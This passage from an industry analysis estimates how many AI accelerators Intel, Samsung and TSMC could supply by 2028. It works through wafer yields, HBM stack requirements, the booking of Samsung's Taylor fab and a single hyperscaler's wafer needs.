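The accelerator figures are upper limits because phone, laptop and server processors would use many of the wafers. Those processors make up most of the business that Intel and Samsung are known or rumoured to be discussing. Memory and packaging would also have to keep pace. At eight HBM stacks each, 400,000 accelerators a month would need 3.2 million stacks a month.

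The 50% yield is close to the earlier estimate for Intel's 18A. At the yields estimated earlier for Samsung and TSMC, a wafer would produce about 11 accelerators at Samsung and 26 at TSMC.

At 26 accelerators a wafer, TSMC would need only about 15,000 wafers to make as many accelerators as Intel and Samsung could make from 25,000 in 2028. By the estimate above, TSMC adds that much capacity in about two months. Intel and Samsung would add little to the industry's total capacity until around 2030.

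The estimates for Samsung are the least certain, because Tesla's share of Taylor's capacity could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of it. *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (Wang, 2026) suggests that other buyers may already be too late. A foundry with unproven yields has an incentive to let such a report circulate, and customers can book capacity without paying for it. But if the report is accurate, the 15,000 wafers for 2028 are already taken, and a hyperscaler signing next year would have to wait for the second Taylor fab.

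These numbers look much larger next to a single buyer's needs. A hyperscaler that wants 20,000 two-die accelerators a month needs only 1,250 wafers, an eighth of Intel's estimated capacity for outside customers in 2028. Either foundry could supply that without a new fab if the hyperscaler had a contract that kept those wafers from going to Xeons or to Tesla, and a design that reached tape-out in 2027.
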